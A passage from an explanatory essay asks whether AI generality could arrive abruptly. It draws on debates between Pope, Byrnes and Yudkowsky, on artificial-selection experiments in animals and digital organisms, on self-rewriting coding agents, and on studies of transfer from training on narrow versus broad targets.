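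Developers usually start each new model from scratch too, but this wastes little compute because each leading model uses far more than its predecessor. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, perfectly reusing the training of all the earlier models would save at most about 11 per cent of the compute needed for the newest.

Pope also argues that humans became able to do more kinds of things because each generation gave the next a wider range of knowledge to learn from, partly through science, and not because of a small change to the brain's design. On this view, we shouldn't expect AI to become suddenly more general without a matching expansion of its training data. This contradicts Yudkowsky's idea of a core of generality more directly than anything in Christiano's argument does.

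Brains still matter, though, because a chimpanzee raised in a human household doesn't learn engineering despite being surrounded by human culture. Some difference between its brain and a child's lets the child absorb what the chimpanzee can't, even if that difference took a long time to evolve.

Pope still thinks AI systems could cause a fast rise in AI capability by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new training data for themselves. He argues that forecasters should study those processes directly, because the history of apes provides no evidence about either.

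### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to be a close guide. But he thinks Pope explained only part of how culture accumulates. Progress requires people to generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope emphasised how much people can take in, and language models resemble humans in that respect. A system that also selected and built on its own ideas could go far beyond existing human knowledge.

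Byrnes illustrates this with mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AI systems can do something similar where an automatic check exists, as in chess or proofs that a computer can verify. Humans built most of mathematics without such a check, relying on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. Discernment also works in subjects such as law and business strategy.

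Selection can sometimes be much cruder. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* also describes experiments in which volunteers improved their results without understanding why the changes worked, as long as they copied successful solutions. Copying is enough when anyone can see which solution works best. Discernment matters more when success is hard to observe or each trial takes a lot of resources, and Byrnes thinks a lack of it limits progress on most of the problems he cares about.

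Byrnes judged that the models publicly available in January 2025 did not combine all these ingredients to any significant degree. A model might correct a mistake during a conversation, but the correction would not permanently change the model. This is a version of the bottleneck that Pope thinks AI lacks, though Pope's argument covers what a network learns in training, and Byrnes is concerned with what it works out afterwards. Byrnes stressed that models with the full combination might appear within a year.

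In Byrnes's story, a designer called Ev takes the place of evolution. She creates humans 100,000 years ago and then leaves them alone. When she returns, they have invented nuclear weapons and video games without any change to her design. Ev corresponds to AI developers, and learning within a human lifetime corresponds to AI training. Byrnes adds that Ev would probably be even more surprised after another 100,000 years, so he doesn't accept that the human jump was a single release of wasted learning.

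The story is good evidence that a fixed design can keep gaining abilities once its users accumulate knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the gains will begin abruptly. Byrnes himself expects the change in AI to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. He and Pope disagree more about whether an important ingredient was still missing than about the speed of the change.

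### Whether another target would have found culture sooner

Optimising directly for generality would not necessarily have produced cumulative culture earlier. Suppose a breeder tests each ape alone on a hundred unfamiliar puzzles and breeds from those that score best. This selects directly for generality, but it doesn't reward copying, because the apes have no one to copy during the tests.

The breeder could let young apes watch experienced ones first, but the reward for better copying would still be small. Raising f from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a learner about 6 per cent more of its elders' techniques and doubles how long each technique lasts. Most of the benefit of longer-lasting techniques goes to later generations, so a breeder who scores individuals would miss it, just as natural selection does. Scoring whole troops over 20 generations would capture more of the benefit, but each round of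 selection would take 20 times as long.

A breeder might also have to get through a stage in which copying does more harm than good. In the simulations described in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already relied on social learning evolved more of it, along with large brains, under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 0.85. When most individuals began by learning alone, which the researchers consider more plausible, the threshold rose to nearly 1. They deliberately made conditions hard for social learning, so the real obstacle may be smaller.

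Rewarding the wrong kind of intelligence could make the obstacle larger. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) found that accurate copying evolves when learning for oneself takes a lot of effort and is infrequent. Breeding apes to solve puzzles alone might make individual learning easier and reduce the advantage of copying. A breeder who rewarded social learning from the start would probably get cumulative culture much sooner than natural selection did. The rise might still be steep once gains began to outpace losses, but it would begin with less capable brains, so the early gains would probably be smaller.

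AI developers don't have to discover culture, since their models start with an enormous written record of it and a computer can copy a trained network exactly. They may still have to build Byrnes's combination of selection and accumulation. Ngo's point about people filling the gaps in AI systems applies here, because people can check which of a system's ideas are worth keeping until the system can do so itself.

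## Experiments with deliberate selection in animals and simulations

Researchers have bred fish, insects, rats and foxes for their brains or behaviour, and have run the same kind of selection on computer programs for thousands of generations. They chose a target and measured the response, and some also checked whether other abilities had improved. None of them aimed for culture or general intelligence.

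### Guppies with larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size relative to body length. They could weigh a brain only by dissecting the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches, killed the parents and then decided which young to keep. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes three separate stocks that began with 75 pairs each. From each stock, the team founded one line with the offspring of the largest-brained quarter of pairs and another with the offspring of the smallest-brained quarter. A difference that appears in all three stocks is unlikely to be due to which fish happened to found a line.

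The lines separated almost at once. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports a 9 per cent gap in relative brain size after two generations, and *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports 13.6 per cent in the fourth. Estimates for the fifth generation range from about 12.5 per cent to the 15.4 per cent in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. The gap grew fastest at the beginning and did not jump later. Breeders can make quick progress with a varied population by sorting its existing genetic variants, but the supply of those variants is limited.

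If the large-brained guppy lines accounted for half of the early gap, their brains grew by about 2 per cent per generation. Hominin brains tripled over roughly three million years, or about 0.001 per cent per generation, which is some 2,000 times slower. Selection could not sustain the guppies' pace for long, and results from fish may not apply to apes, but the comparison is in line with the fossil-based estimates that consistent selection would have been faster.

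Whether the fish became more capable in general is less clear. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013), Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their finding that large-brained females did better in a learning task, after the biologists Healy and Rowe had challenged that interpretation. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned the route through a maze to a female faster. But when researchers gave 96 females from the seventh generation a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict how they learned.

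Temperament also makes the results harder to interpret. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) linked larger brains to a more proactive personality. A larger-brained fish might therefore get through a maze sooner because it is bolder, even if it is no better at learning.

Unlike natural selection, the breeders' selection rule also ignored the energy a brain uses. It counted only brain size, and the guppies were fed six days a week. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* followed up on these energy demands by examining the fish's feeding, digestion and growth. Direct selection may be fast partly because the breeders protect the animals from its side effects.

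### Insects and rats selected for learning

Brain size is only a proxy for ability, so other researchers selected on performance itself. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection* describes an experiment on a small parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*. Each female laid her eggs in fly pupae on a yellow or a blue background. A day later the researchers put her in a tube with one yellow end and one blue end, and they bred the next generation only from females that chose the colour they had been trained on. Within ten generations all four selected lines had become significantly better at forming the association, while the four control lines showed no consistent change. But the researchers selected for only one kind of association, and a better memory for the colour of an egg-laying site could leave most of a wasp's other abilities unchanged.

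In the best-known experiment of this type, published by Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki in 2002, fruit flies had to learn which of two egg-laying surfaces had carried a bitter substance. The flies evolved to learn faster and remember for longer. *Conditioning Individual Mosquitoes to an Odor* cites Mery and Kawecki's suggestion that such selection affects more than a single simple association. If so, the gain was somewhat general, though still limited to learning.

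Selecting for learning doesn't always improve it. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, researchers tried to breed fruit flies that learned better in a Y-shaped maze with smell as the cue. The flies' learning and memory did not change, but their climbing did, possibly because a fly's score in a maze depends on how it moves as well as on what it remembers. Breeding from the best scorers may therefore have selected for something other than learning. A developer who uses a badly chosen benchmark could make the same mistake.

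The longest-studied case began in 1927, when the psychologist Robert Tryon started breeding rats for how well they ran a maze. *Tolman and Tryon* (Innis, 1992) credits Tryon's teacher, Edward Tolman, with the first published study of this kind and Tryon with the first major long-term one. Each rat ran a maze with 17 blind alleys 19 times, and its score was the number of times it entered a blind alley. After seven generations of breeding for high and low scores, the scores of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats hardly overlapped, according to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*.

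In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode told students that ordinary rats were maze-bright or maze-dull, and the supposedly bright ones scored slightly better. Some readers concluded that Tryon's results might also reflect the experimenters' expectations. *Tryon's Rat Experiment* rejects that reading because Tryon's machinery recorded the runs with nobody handling the rats, and the differences he bred were far larger than those Rosenthal and Fode found.

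In a 1949 monograph, L. V. Searle examined what the rats had inherited. According to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, follow-up work found that the change was mostly specific to running mazes and did not reflect a general factor of intelligence. By the correlated-traits formula, if the genetic correlation between maze scores and general ability were 0.1, and both were equally heritable, ten generations of breeding for maze scores would improve general ability about as much as one generation of breeding for it directly.

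Tryon's rats were not bred for general ability, so they are poor evidence that it is hard to breed for. They show how quickly selection for performance in one setting can produce specialists.

### Foxes that read human gestures

Selection can also improve an ability that breeders did not select for. According to *Animal Evolution* (2005), researchers have bred red foxes for tameness since 1959, choosing animals that approached people without fear or aggression. After 45 years, or at most about 45 generations because foxes breed once a year, Brian Hare and his colleagues tested whether kits could follow human gestures. Kits from the tame population did as well as dog puppies and better than kits from a control population, although neither fox population had been bred for this skill.

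Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes one interpretation of such results. Foxes and wolves may already have had the social skills they needed, but were too frightened of people, or too uninterested in them, to use those skills on humans. On this account, breeders who selected against fear released ability that had already built up, as in the neglected-component model.

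*Human-like social skills in dogs?* (2005) points to differences in temperament between chimpanzees and humans and suggests that a similar process may have been an important catalyst in human evolution. If so, a modest change in temperament could have produced a large change in what our ancestors did together. But Hare's team compared the two fox populations at only one point in their history, so the experiment can't show whether the skill appeared gradually or within a few generations. It also concerns a single social ability, and a fox that follows a pointing finger hasn't necessarily become better at anything else.

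### Digital organisms and partial credit

Simulations run for far more generations than animal experiments, and researchers can inspect every ancestor. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used a program called Avida, whose "organisms" are short computer programs that copy themselves. Copying errors act as mutations, and the organisms compete for the energy they need to run their instructions. The starting organism was 50 instructions long and could only reproduce.

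Organisms earned extra energy by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The simplest functions multiplied an organism's energy supply by 2, and the rewards grew with difficulty up to a multiple of 32 for the hardest function, EQU. EQU compares two strings and returns a 1 wherever their bits match. Only one of the 26 available instructions is a logic operation, and an organism has to carry it out at least five times, in the right arrangement, to perform EQU.

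The researchers ran 50 populations of 3,600 organisms for the equivalent of nearly 16,000 ancestral generations, and EQU evolved in 23 of them. In 50 more populations, they kept the reward for EQU but removed the rewards for the other eight functions, and EQU evolved in none. These populations tested about 21 million different genomes each on average, compared with 12 million when all nine functions were rewarded, because their genomes tended to be smaller and they reproduced faster. A result of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 per cent, but the difference from 23 out of 50 is far too large to be due to chance.

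This is the clearest published evidence that selecting directly for an ability can fail when the steps towards it earn no reward. It also supports Shah's advice to reward early signs of the desired ability.

Shah's breeder, however, had to know which early signs mattered. Lenski's team tested how much of this knowledge the method needs. They ran 36 further regimes, each without rewards for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when all nine functions were rewarded, a difference that could easily be chance. No single simpler function was essential. A breeder who doesn't know the route can apparently succeed by rewarding a broad enough set of related tasks, which supports making breadth the target.

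Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment by choosing a goal that could be built from useful simpler parts. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such parts. This is a fair defence of Darwin's theory, but it leaves open whether general intelligence is also built from parts that are each useful.

#### A jump that partial credit did not remove

Rewarding the simpler functions made it possible for EQU to evolve, but it still appeared abruptly. In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first organism that could perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. In the population the researchers studied most closely, that mutation also destroyed a simpler function. Under the reward schedule, gaining EQU multiplied the organism's energy supply by 32 and losing the simpler function divided it by 4, so the supply rose eightfold in one step.

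That step followed long preparation. Disabling any one of 35 of the organism's 60 instructions destroyed the new function, and 22 of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions. All but one of the instructions that had evolved since the ancestor were in place before EQU first worked. Someone who saw only the parent and the offspring would correctly conclude that a tiny change had produced a complex ability, but might wrongly conclude that such abilities evolve easily. People comparing chimpanzees with humans can easily make the same mistake.

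One of the preparatory mutations, immediately before EQU appeared, knocked out one of the simplest functions and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the descendant, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended on a harmful mutation in this way. A breeder who discarded every organism that scored below its parent would have lost the lineages that led to EQU in those three populations.

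The experiment also suggests that rewarding every function except EQU would probably have failed to produce EQU in most cases. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU damaged other functions or slowed reproduction, so it would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded. Selection would usually have removed the ability, even after the simpler functions it built on had evolved. Rewarding only EQU also failed in this simulation.

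### Rewarding novelty in a maze

Lenski's populations failed because the target gave them no information. A target can also give the wrong information, and Lehman and Stanley measured how much this can harm a search. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. Another ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing where no earlier robot had.

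In a maze with several dead ends near the exit, the search for novelty found a successful network in 39 of 40 runs. The search for progress towards the exit succeeded in 3, no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4. In an easier maze both searches always succeeded, but the search for progress needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with about 18,000 for the search for novelty. The search for novelty also produced simpler networks in that maze, with about 25 connections compared with 67.

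Lehman and Stanley connect this with a minority view in biology. Stephen Jay Gould, Michael Lynch and others have argued that complexity increased in evolution mostly without selection for it, and that strong selection can even hinder that increase by eliminating anything that departs from what already works. If they are right, having no target for intelligence may have helped natural selection produce it. People usually assume nearly the opposite, that engineers will produce intelligence sooner because they are trying to.

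However, the success of novelty search depended partly on the maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, a robot could do something new by wandering off in a fresh direction, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding progress did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100. The researchers had also defined novelty as a new finishing position, which is a sensible choice if you know that the task is to reach a particular place. When they counted two robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the exit, the success rate fell to 11 in 40.

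Selecting for novelty therefore requires knowing which differences matter instead of knowing the route. Those differences are easy to specify for a maze, but nobody knows how to specify them for general intelligence. The winning networks were not general either. Each could get through one maze, and the variety was between individuals in the population.

POET, a system that Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, generates obstacle courses while training agents to cross them, and it lets agents move between courses. On some courses, agents trained directly failed, but agents that had trained on other courses first succeeded. A designer often would not have planned the sequence of courses that led to success, which is why keeping a varied collection of problems and partial solutions can work better than a carefully graded curriculum.

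### Programs that rewrite themselves

More recent systems apply selection to programs built around language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The agent studies records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its source code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

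After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. They ran the same comparisons on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
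| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The collapse without an archive is weak evidence against direct optimisation, because that version continues from the newest working agent even if that agent is worse than its parent, so one bad edit holds back everything after it. The version that always builds on the highest scorer is much closer to direct optimisation, and it achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both tests. Direct optimisation therefore worked here, but less well than a search that also kept weaker agents.

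The reserve helped because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a search that built only on the highest scorer would have abandoned them. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though. On Polyglot it was four problems out of 50. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on that test and got fairly stable results, but a single SWE-bench run takes about two weeks.

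Some of the gain carried over to problems that the search had not used. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 per cent for the first agent on the full test. This was close to the 30.7 per cent achieved by optimising directly on Polyglot. The gain was smaller for the best agent from the Polyglot run, which scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. With different language models inside it, the Polyglot agent beat the first agent by only about one percentage point.

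The language model stayed the same in all of these runs. The agents gained better editing tools and began making several attempts and choosing among them. This is more like people improving their tools and methods than like the evolution of a better brain.

#### Later versions with broader targets

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that rewriting an agent is a programming task. An agent that gets better at programming therefore also gets better at improving itself, whereas getting better at writing poetry would not have this benefit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tried to remove this dependence by letting the system edit the procedure that generates improvements as well as the agent that does the work. They also gave it two very different tasks in the same run: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing reward functions for training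 a simulated four-legged robot.

Over five runs, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71 on unseen papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the robot task. Without the archive, the medians were 0 and 0.12. The first agent scored 0 on paper review only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so the score couldn't distinguish a good judge of papers from a bad one until a version got the format right. Fixing the format would be trivial for a person, but the search without an archive usually failed to do it.

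The original Darwin Gödel Machine also had a median of 0 on both tasks, because its designers had built its improvement procedure for programming. Adapting the procedure by hand raised the medians to 0.59 and 0.35. The new system, which automates this adjustment, had no statistically significant advantage over the hand-adapted version.

The most relevant result for generality comes from an unfamiliar third task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues had systems that had evolved on papers and robots build graders, without further changes to the improvement procedure. These systems built much better graders than the starting system could, and nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure rather than from the agent that had done the earlier tasks. The researchers caution that the language models were frozen and the sets of tasks fixed, and that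 they have not shown improvement that accelerates itself.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects parents using a measure of the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can be worth keeping if its descendants do well, so a deliberate search can retain a useful backward step.

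### How far the results reach

The animal experiments succeeded quickly because selection rewarded partial progress. A guppy with a slightly larger brain, or a rat that entered one fewer blind alley, was more likely to be bred. Selection did not help populations of digital organisms that were rewarded only for performing the logic function EQU. Whether direct optimisation for generality would produce a smooth curve therefore depends partly on whether slightly general systems can be scored. A test battery with easy, medium and hard problems could do this, provided that doing well on the easy problems leads towards solving the hard ones.

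The experiments cover too short a range to rule out Yudkowsky's threshold. The guppy lines differed in brain size by about 15 per cent, far less than humans and chimpanzees do. Even the separate rat experiment in *The Inheritance of Brightness and Dullness in Maze Learning Ability* (Heron, 1941), which reached its 16th generation, covered the equivalent of only about 400 years of human evolution. We would expect a steady response over so short a range whether or not there is a threshold further on.

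Simulations can run for many generations, but the systems they evolve are very small. Avida's genomes contained between 49 and 356 instructions when EQU first appeared. The coding agents are much larger, but their searches lasted only 80 or 100 rounds and depended on language models that others had already trained on human writing.

Selection for breadth is almost untested. The nearest case is Lenski's original setting, which multiplied an organism's rewards for nine functions, so an organism did best by performing all of them. In the population that the researchers followed in detail, the dominant organism at the end could perform all nine. But the researchers had fixed the list of functions in advance, and generality also includes tasks outside it. An equivalent experiment in animals would breed the individuals with the best total score over many different problems, then test their descendants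 on new ones.

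## Training experiments that compare narrow and broad targets

AI researchers have come closer than breeders to selecting for breadth. They can train one network on millions of tasks and test it on tasks that were not in its training. They can also train similar networks on narrower sets of tasks and compare the results, though few have done so with everything else equal.

### Specialists, and a model of all text

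In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero on three board games and 57 Atari video games. MuZero learns to predict good moves, the likely outcome and the immediate reward, and uses these predictions to look ahead. In the board games, its target was the result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

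Training lasted a million steps per game, or about 12 hours for Atari. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program with the rules of the board games built in. MuZero's median Atari score was 2,041 per cent, on a scale where human testers score 100 per cent.

The researchers trained MuZero separately on each game, so the same training method worked across many games, but each network learned only one. When Yudkowsky compared MuZero with a chimpanzee at Atari games, he was comparing the chimpanzee with dozens of separate networks. MuZero shows that a narrow target can produce superhuman skill quickly. It doesn't show whether a broader target would make generality arrive sooner or more smoothly, because the experiment did not include a network trained on all the games at once.

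GPT-3 was one network trained on one target, predicting text, but the text covered almost every subject. The network had 175 billion parameters, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives its training data as 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports GPT-3's results on 42 benchmarks. In some tests the model was given only a description of the task, and in others it was also given examples, typically 10 to 100. Its parameters stayed fixed. Scores rose steadily with model size when there were no examples, and faster when there were. The ability to pick up a task from examples was a by-product, since it was not part of the training target. However, these tests varied the size of the model and not the breadth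 of its training data. To isolate the effect of breadth, we would need a second GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens of, say, legal documents.

DeepMind's Gato extended the same approach beyond text. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes how DeepMind converted recordings of 604 tasks into sequences of tokens and trained one network to predict the outputs. With the same parameters, Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. One network can therefore hold hundreds of very different skills, but performing trained tasks is not the same as transfer, in which training on some tasks improves performance on untrained ones.

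### Agents trained to adapt

Two other DeepMind projects, from the years before and after Gato, optimised for something much closer to generality. In XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world, a program generates enormous numbers of landscapes and games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes successive generations of agents, each of which first learned from the best agent of the previous one. The researchers judged the agents by percentiles of their scores across many tasks, so an agent could not make up for widespread failure by excelling at a few games. The final agents rarely failed completely on tasks kept out of training, and with further training they quickly learned some complex tasks of unfamiliar kinds. However, the researchers kept revising the measure as the agents improved, so the results across generations don't form a single curve on a fixed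 scale.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA in an expanded version of XLand with at least 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. In one task, AdA has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. A hidden rule turns one pair of objects into the cube, while another rule destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA gets several trials and keeps its memory when the world resets between them, so it can experiment first and use what it has learned later. During training, its reward depended on how well it did this across a huge variety of tasks, so the target was the ability to work out unfamiliar tasks rather than any particular skill.

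The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, without changing its parameters. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80 per cent of them. On another 30 tasks, designed by hand, AdA improved from trial to trial about as fast as human players who had practised the controls. Training the main version took about five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips, including a week to train a smaller agent that it imitated at first.

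AdA failed some of the hand-designed tasks that people could solve. In one, two objects had to end up close together, but lifting or touching either one destroyed it. Human players pushed them with a third object. The task generator almost never produced situations that required a tool, and AdA didn't discover tool use. It could adapt to new combinations of familiar elements, which is a good deal more than Gato's tests showed, but it didn't make the kind of leap that Yudkowsky means by deep generality.

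### How AdA's ability grew

The team trained AdA with seven sizes of Transformer, the part of the network that handles memory, from 6 million to 265 million parameters. Scores on held-out tasks rose with size, without a sudden jump. Let S be the score as a fraction of what an agent with further training on the test tasks achieved, and N the number of parameters. The results lay close to a straight line when the team plotted −log(1 − S) against log N, which implies

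1 − S ≈ A · N^(−b)

The shortfall from a full score therefore shrinks as a power of the network's size. If b were 0.3, each tenfold increase in size would halve the shortfall, so a score of 60 per cent would rise to 80 and then to 90. The line was steeper when AdA had more trials. As with GPT-3, increasing the network's size improved learning on the spot more than it improved first attempts.

The curve is smooth under a target close to generality, as Christiano would expect. But it covers only a 44-fold range of network sizes, and a threshold could lie outside that range. The experiment also used a single world, and the held-out tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. The team trained every network for the same number of steps, so the larger ones used more compute.

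When the team compared the networks at an equal budget of 2 × 10²⁰ operations, the curve changed shape, with scores peaking at around 57 million parameters and then falling. This budget gave the smallest network 97 billion training steps and the largest only 5 billion. Part of the fall may have been due to inefficient software, because large networks were disproportionately slow at choosing actions. When the team counted only the operations spent on learning, larger networks still did better, though the advantage was smaller.

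The team also compared a pool of 200 million training tasks with one of 25 billion, using the same networks for the same 25 billion steps. The larger pool gave better scores on held-out tasks. The benefit was greater for a network of 75 million parameters than for one of 23 million, and it was most noticeable on the tasks where the agent did worst. Of the early experiments, this comes nearest to varying breadth at fixed compute. But two pools are too few to show the shape of a curve, and people wouldn't normally call 200 million tasks a narrow target.

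The kind of variety mattered as well as the number of tasks. When all training took place in an empty room, networks larger than 42 million parameters did worse than smaller ones. With varied landscapes, scores kept rising with network size up to 75 million parameters, the largest size in that comparison. The agents in the two settings had imitated different teachers, so the landscapes may not explain the whole difference.

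Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard for AdA to learn from, so variety alone was not enough. Two automatic methods of choosing tasks greatly improved the results. One kept a task only if AdA's scores on it varied, were not already high, and differed from those of an agent that did nothing. The other kept returning to the tasks on which AdA's predictions of reward were most wrong. The chosen tasks became harder as AdA improved, though neither method was designed to make that happen. Shah's monkey breeder could likewise use the monkeys' results to choose the next tasks, given enough tasks of every difficulty.

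### When more variety slows learning

Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) found, in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, that broader training is not always better, so optimising directly for generality may not mean using as many tasks as possible. They built Banyan, a small grid world in which an agent makes a requested object by combining or transforming others. The agent sees the map and the goal but has to discover the recipe. The researchers could vary the maps, the objects and the structure of the recipes separately, and trained the agents from scratch.

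The agents trained on one set of tasks and then switched to another. Those that had trained on few tasks did much worse after the switch, while those that had trained on many did almost as well at the start of the new set as at the end of the old one. Broader training helped less in a second simulation, where an agent pushed objects around. Its success rate fell by about 95 percentage points at the switch after training on a single assignment of objects to tasks, and by about 50 points after training on 1,000 assignments.

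The researchers then put agents through ten sets of tasks in a row. With 16 maps and 16 recipe structures per set, success at the end of each set rose from about 69 per cent in the first to 94 per cent in the tenth. With 256 of each, it was 79 per cent in the third set and still only 81 per cent in the tenth. Yet the agents in this more varied condition improved on the first set from 77 to 93 per cent by the end, although they had not practised it since. Seth and colleagues suggest that these agents kept improving at what all the tasks had in common but became worse at learning what was particular to each new set.

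In this experiment, the broader target made the curve smoother but also flatter. Part of the difference may arise because a set with 256 recipe structures is harder to master than one with 16. But larger networks, a different type of memory and three techniques for continual learning did not restore the improvement, and the same pattern appeared in a physics game called Kinetix. The researchers changed these components one at a time and tested nothing near the size of a modern language model. The result is still evidence against assuming that more breadth always means faster growth.

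### From mathematics to everything else

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming in the later stages of training, because a computer can check the answers. If rewarding correct mathematics also made a model better at law or medicine, a narrow target would produce general ability as a by-product.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found little sign of this. They compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and fields that depend on knowledge, such as medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains that a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. Ten of the 18 improved in their own domains and six improved outside them. One gained 30 points in its own domains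 and lost 23 elsewhere, while another gained about 25 in both.

Because the published models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the same settings and 40,000 problems for each. Each copy trained on one domain: mathematics, programming or knowledge-based subjects. None improved significantly overall outside its own domain. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points elsewhere. It got better at programming, which involves similar step-by-step reasoning, but worse at the knowledge-based tests.

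The copy trained on knowledge-based subjects got better at mathematics but worse at the knowledge-based tests. "Knowledge" covers tasks as different as reading contracts and answering medical questions, so practising some of them may not help with others. *FEAST* (2026), which presents a method for choosing training problems, similarly argues that problems from different domains may exercise the same skill, and that problems from one domain may teach a model quite different amounts. The number of domains in a training set is therefore a poor measure of how broad the target is.

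The most telling result for the curve of capability growth is that the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere widened during training, then levelled off after about one pass through the problems. In the model of correlated traits, this would happen if the correlation between mathematics and other abilities fell over time. Early practice may improve habits that help with many tasks, while later practice may mainly improve the ability to solve problems like those in the training set. One exception, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, which suggests that the starting model matters.

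### A more hopeful result

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, report much better transfer. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on mathematics alone. One version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated worked solutions written by a larger model. The table gives average scores in per cent.

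| Tests | Before | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the second score in the last column, but the four results behind it average 51.0.)

The two versions were trained on the same mathematics and scored similarly on it, yet the one trained with reinforcement learning became better at conversation and the other became much worse. How a process pursues its target can therefore matter as much as how broad the target is. The researchers measured the networks' internal activity and word choice, and found that reinforcement learning had changed the original model less. Some of its advantage may come from doing less damage to general abilities the model already had.

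The gain in other reasoning also depends heavily on one test. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain in other domains by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, they obtained a transfer to other reasoning of about 80 per cent. But that figure includes ACPBench, a test of planning, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent, a relative gain of more than 500 per cent. Without that test, the published scores give a transfer of about 15 per cent. Imitating solutions raised the ACPBench score slightly more, to 68.6 per cent. All the versions may have learned something about planning from mathematics, but they may also have simply learned to finish an answer in the form the test required.

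This possibility would help reconcile the two papers. Huan and colleagues started with a model fresh from pretraining, and such models often score lower on tests than their knowledge would allow. Hu and colleagues excluded these models because they may not respond coherently or follow basic instructions. A model that has already learned to respond coherently and follow instructions has fewer easy gains left in other subjects. The experiments also used different kinds of models and tests, so the starting point is probably not the only reason for the disagreement.

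### Rewarding six domains at once

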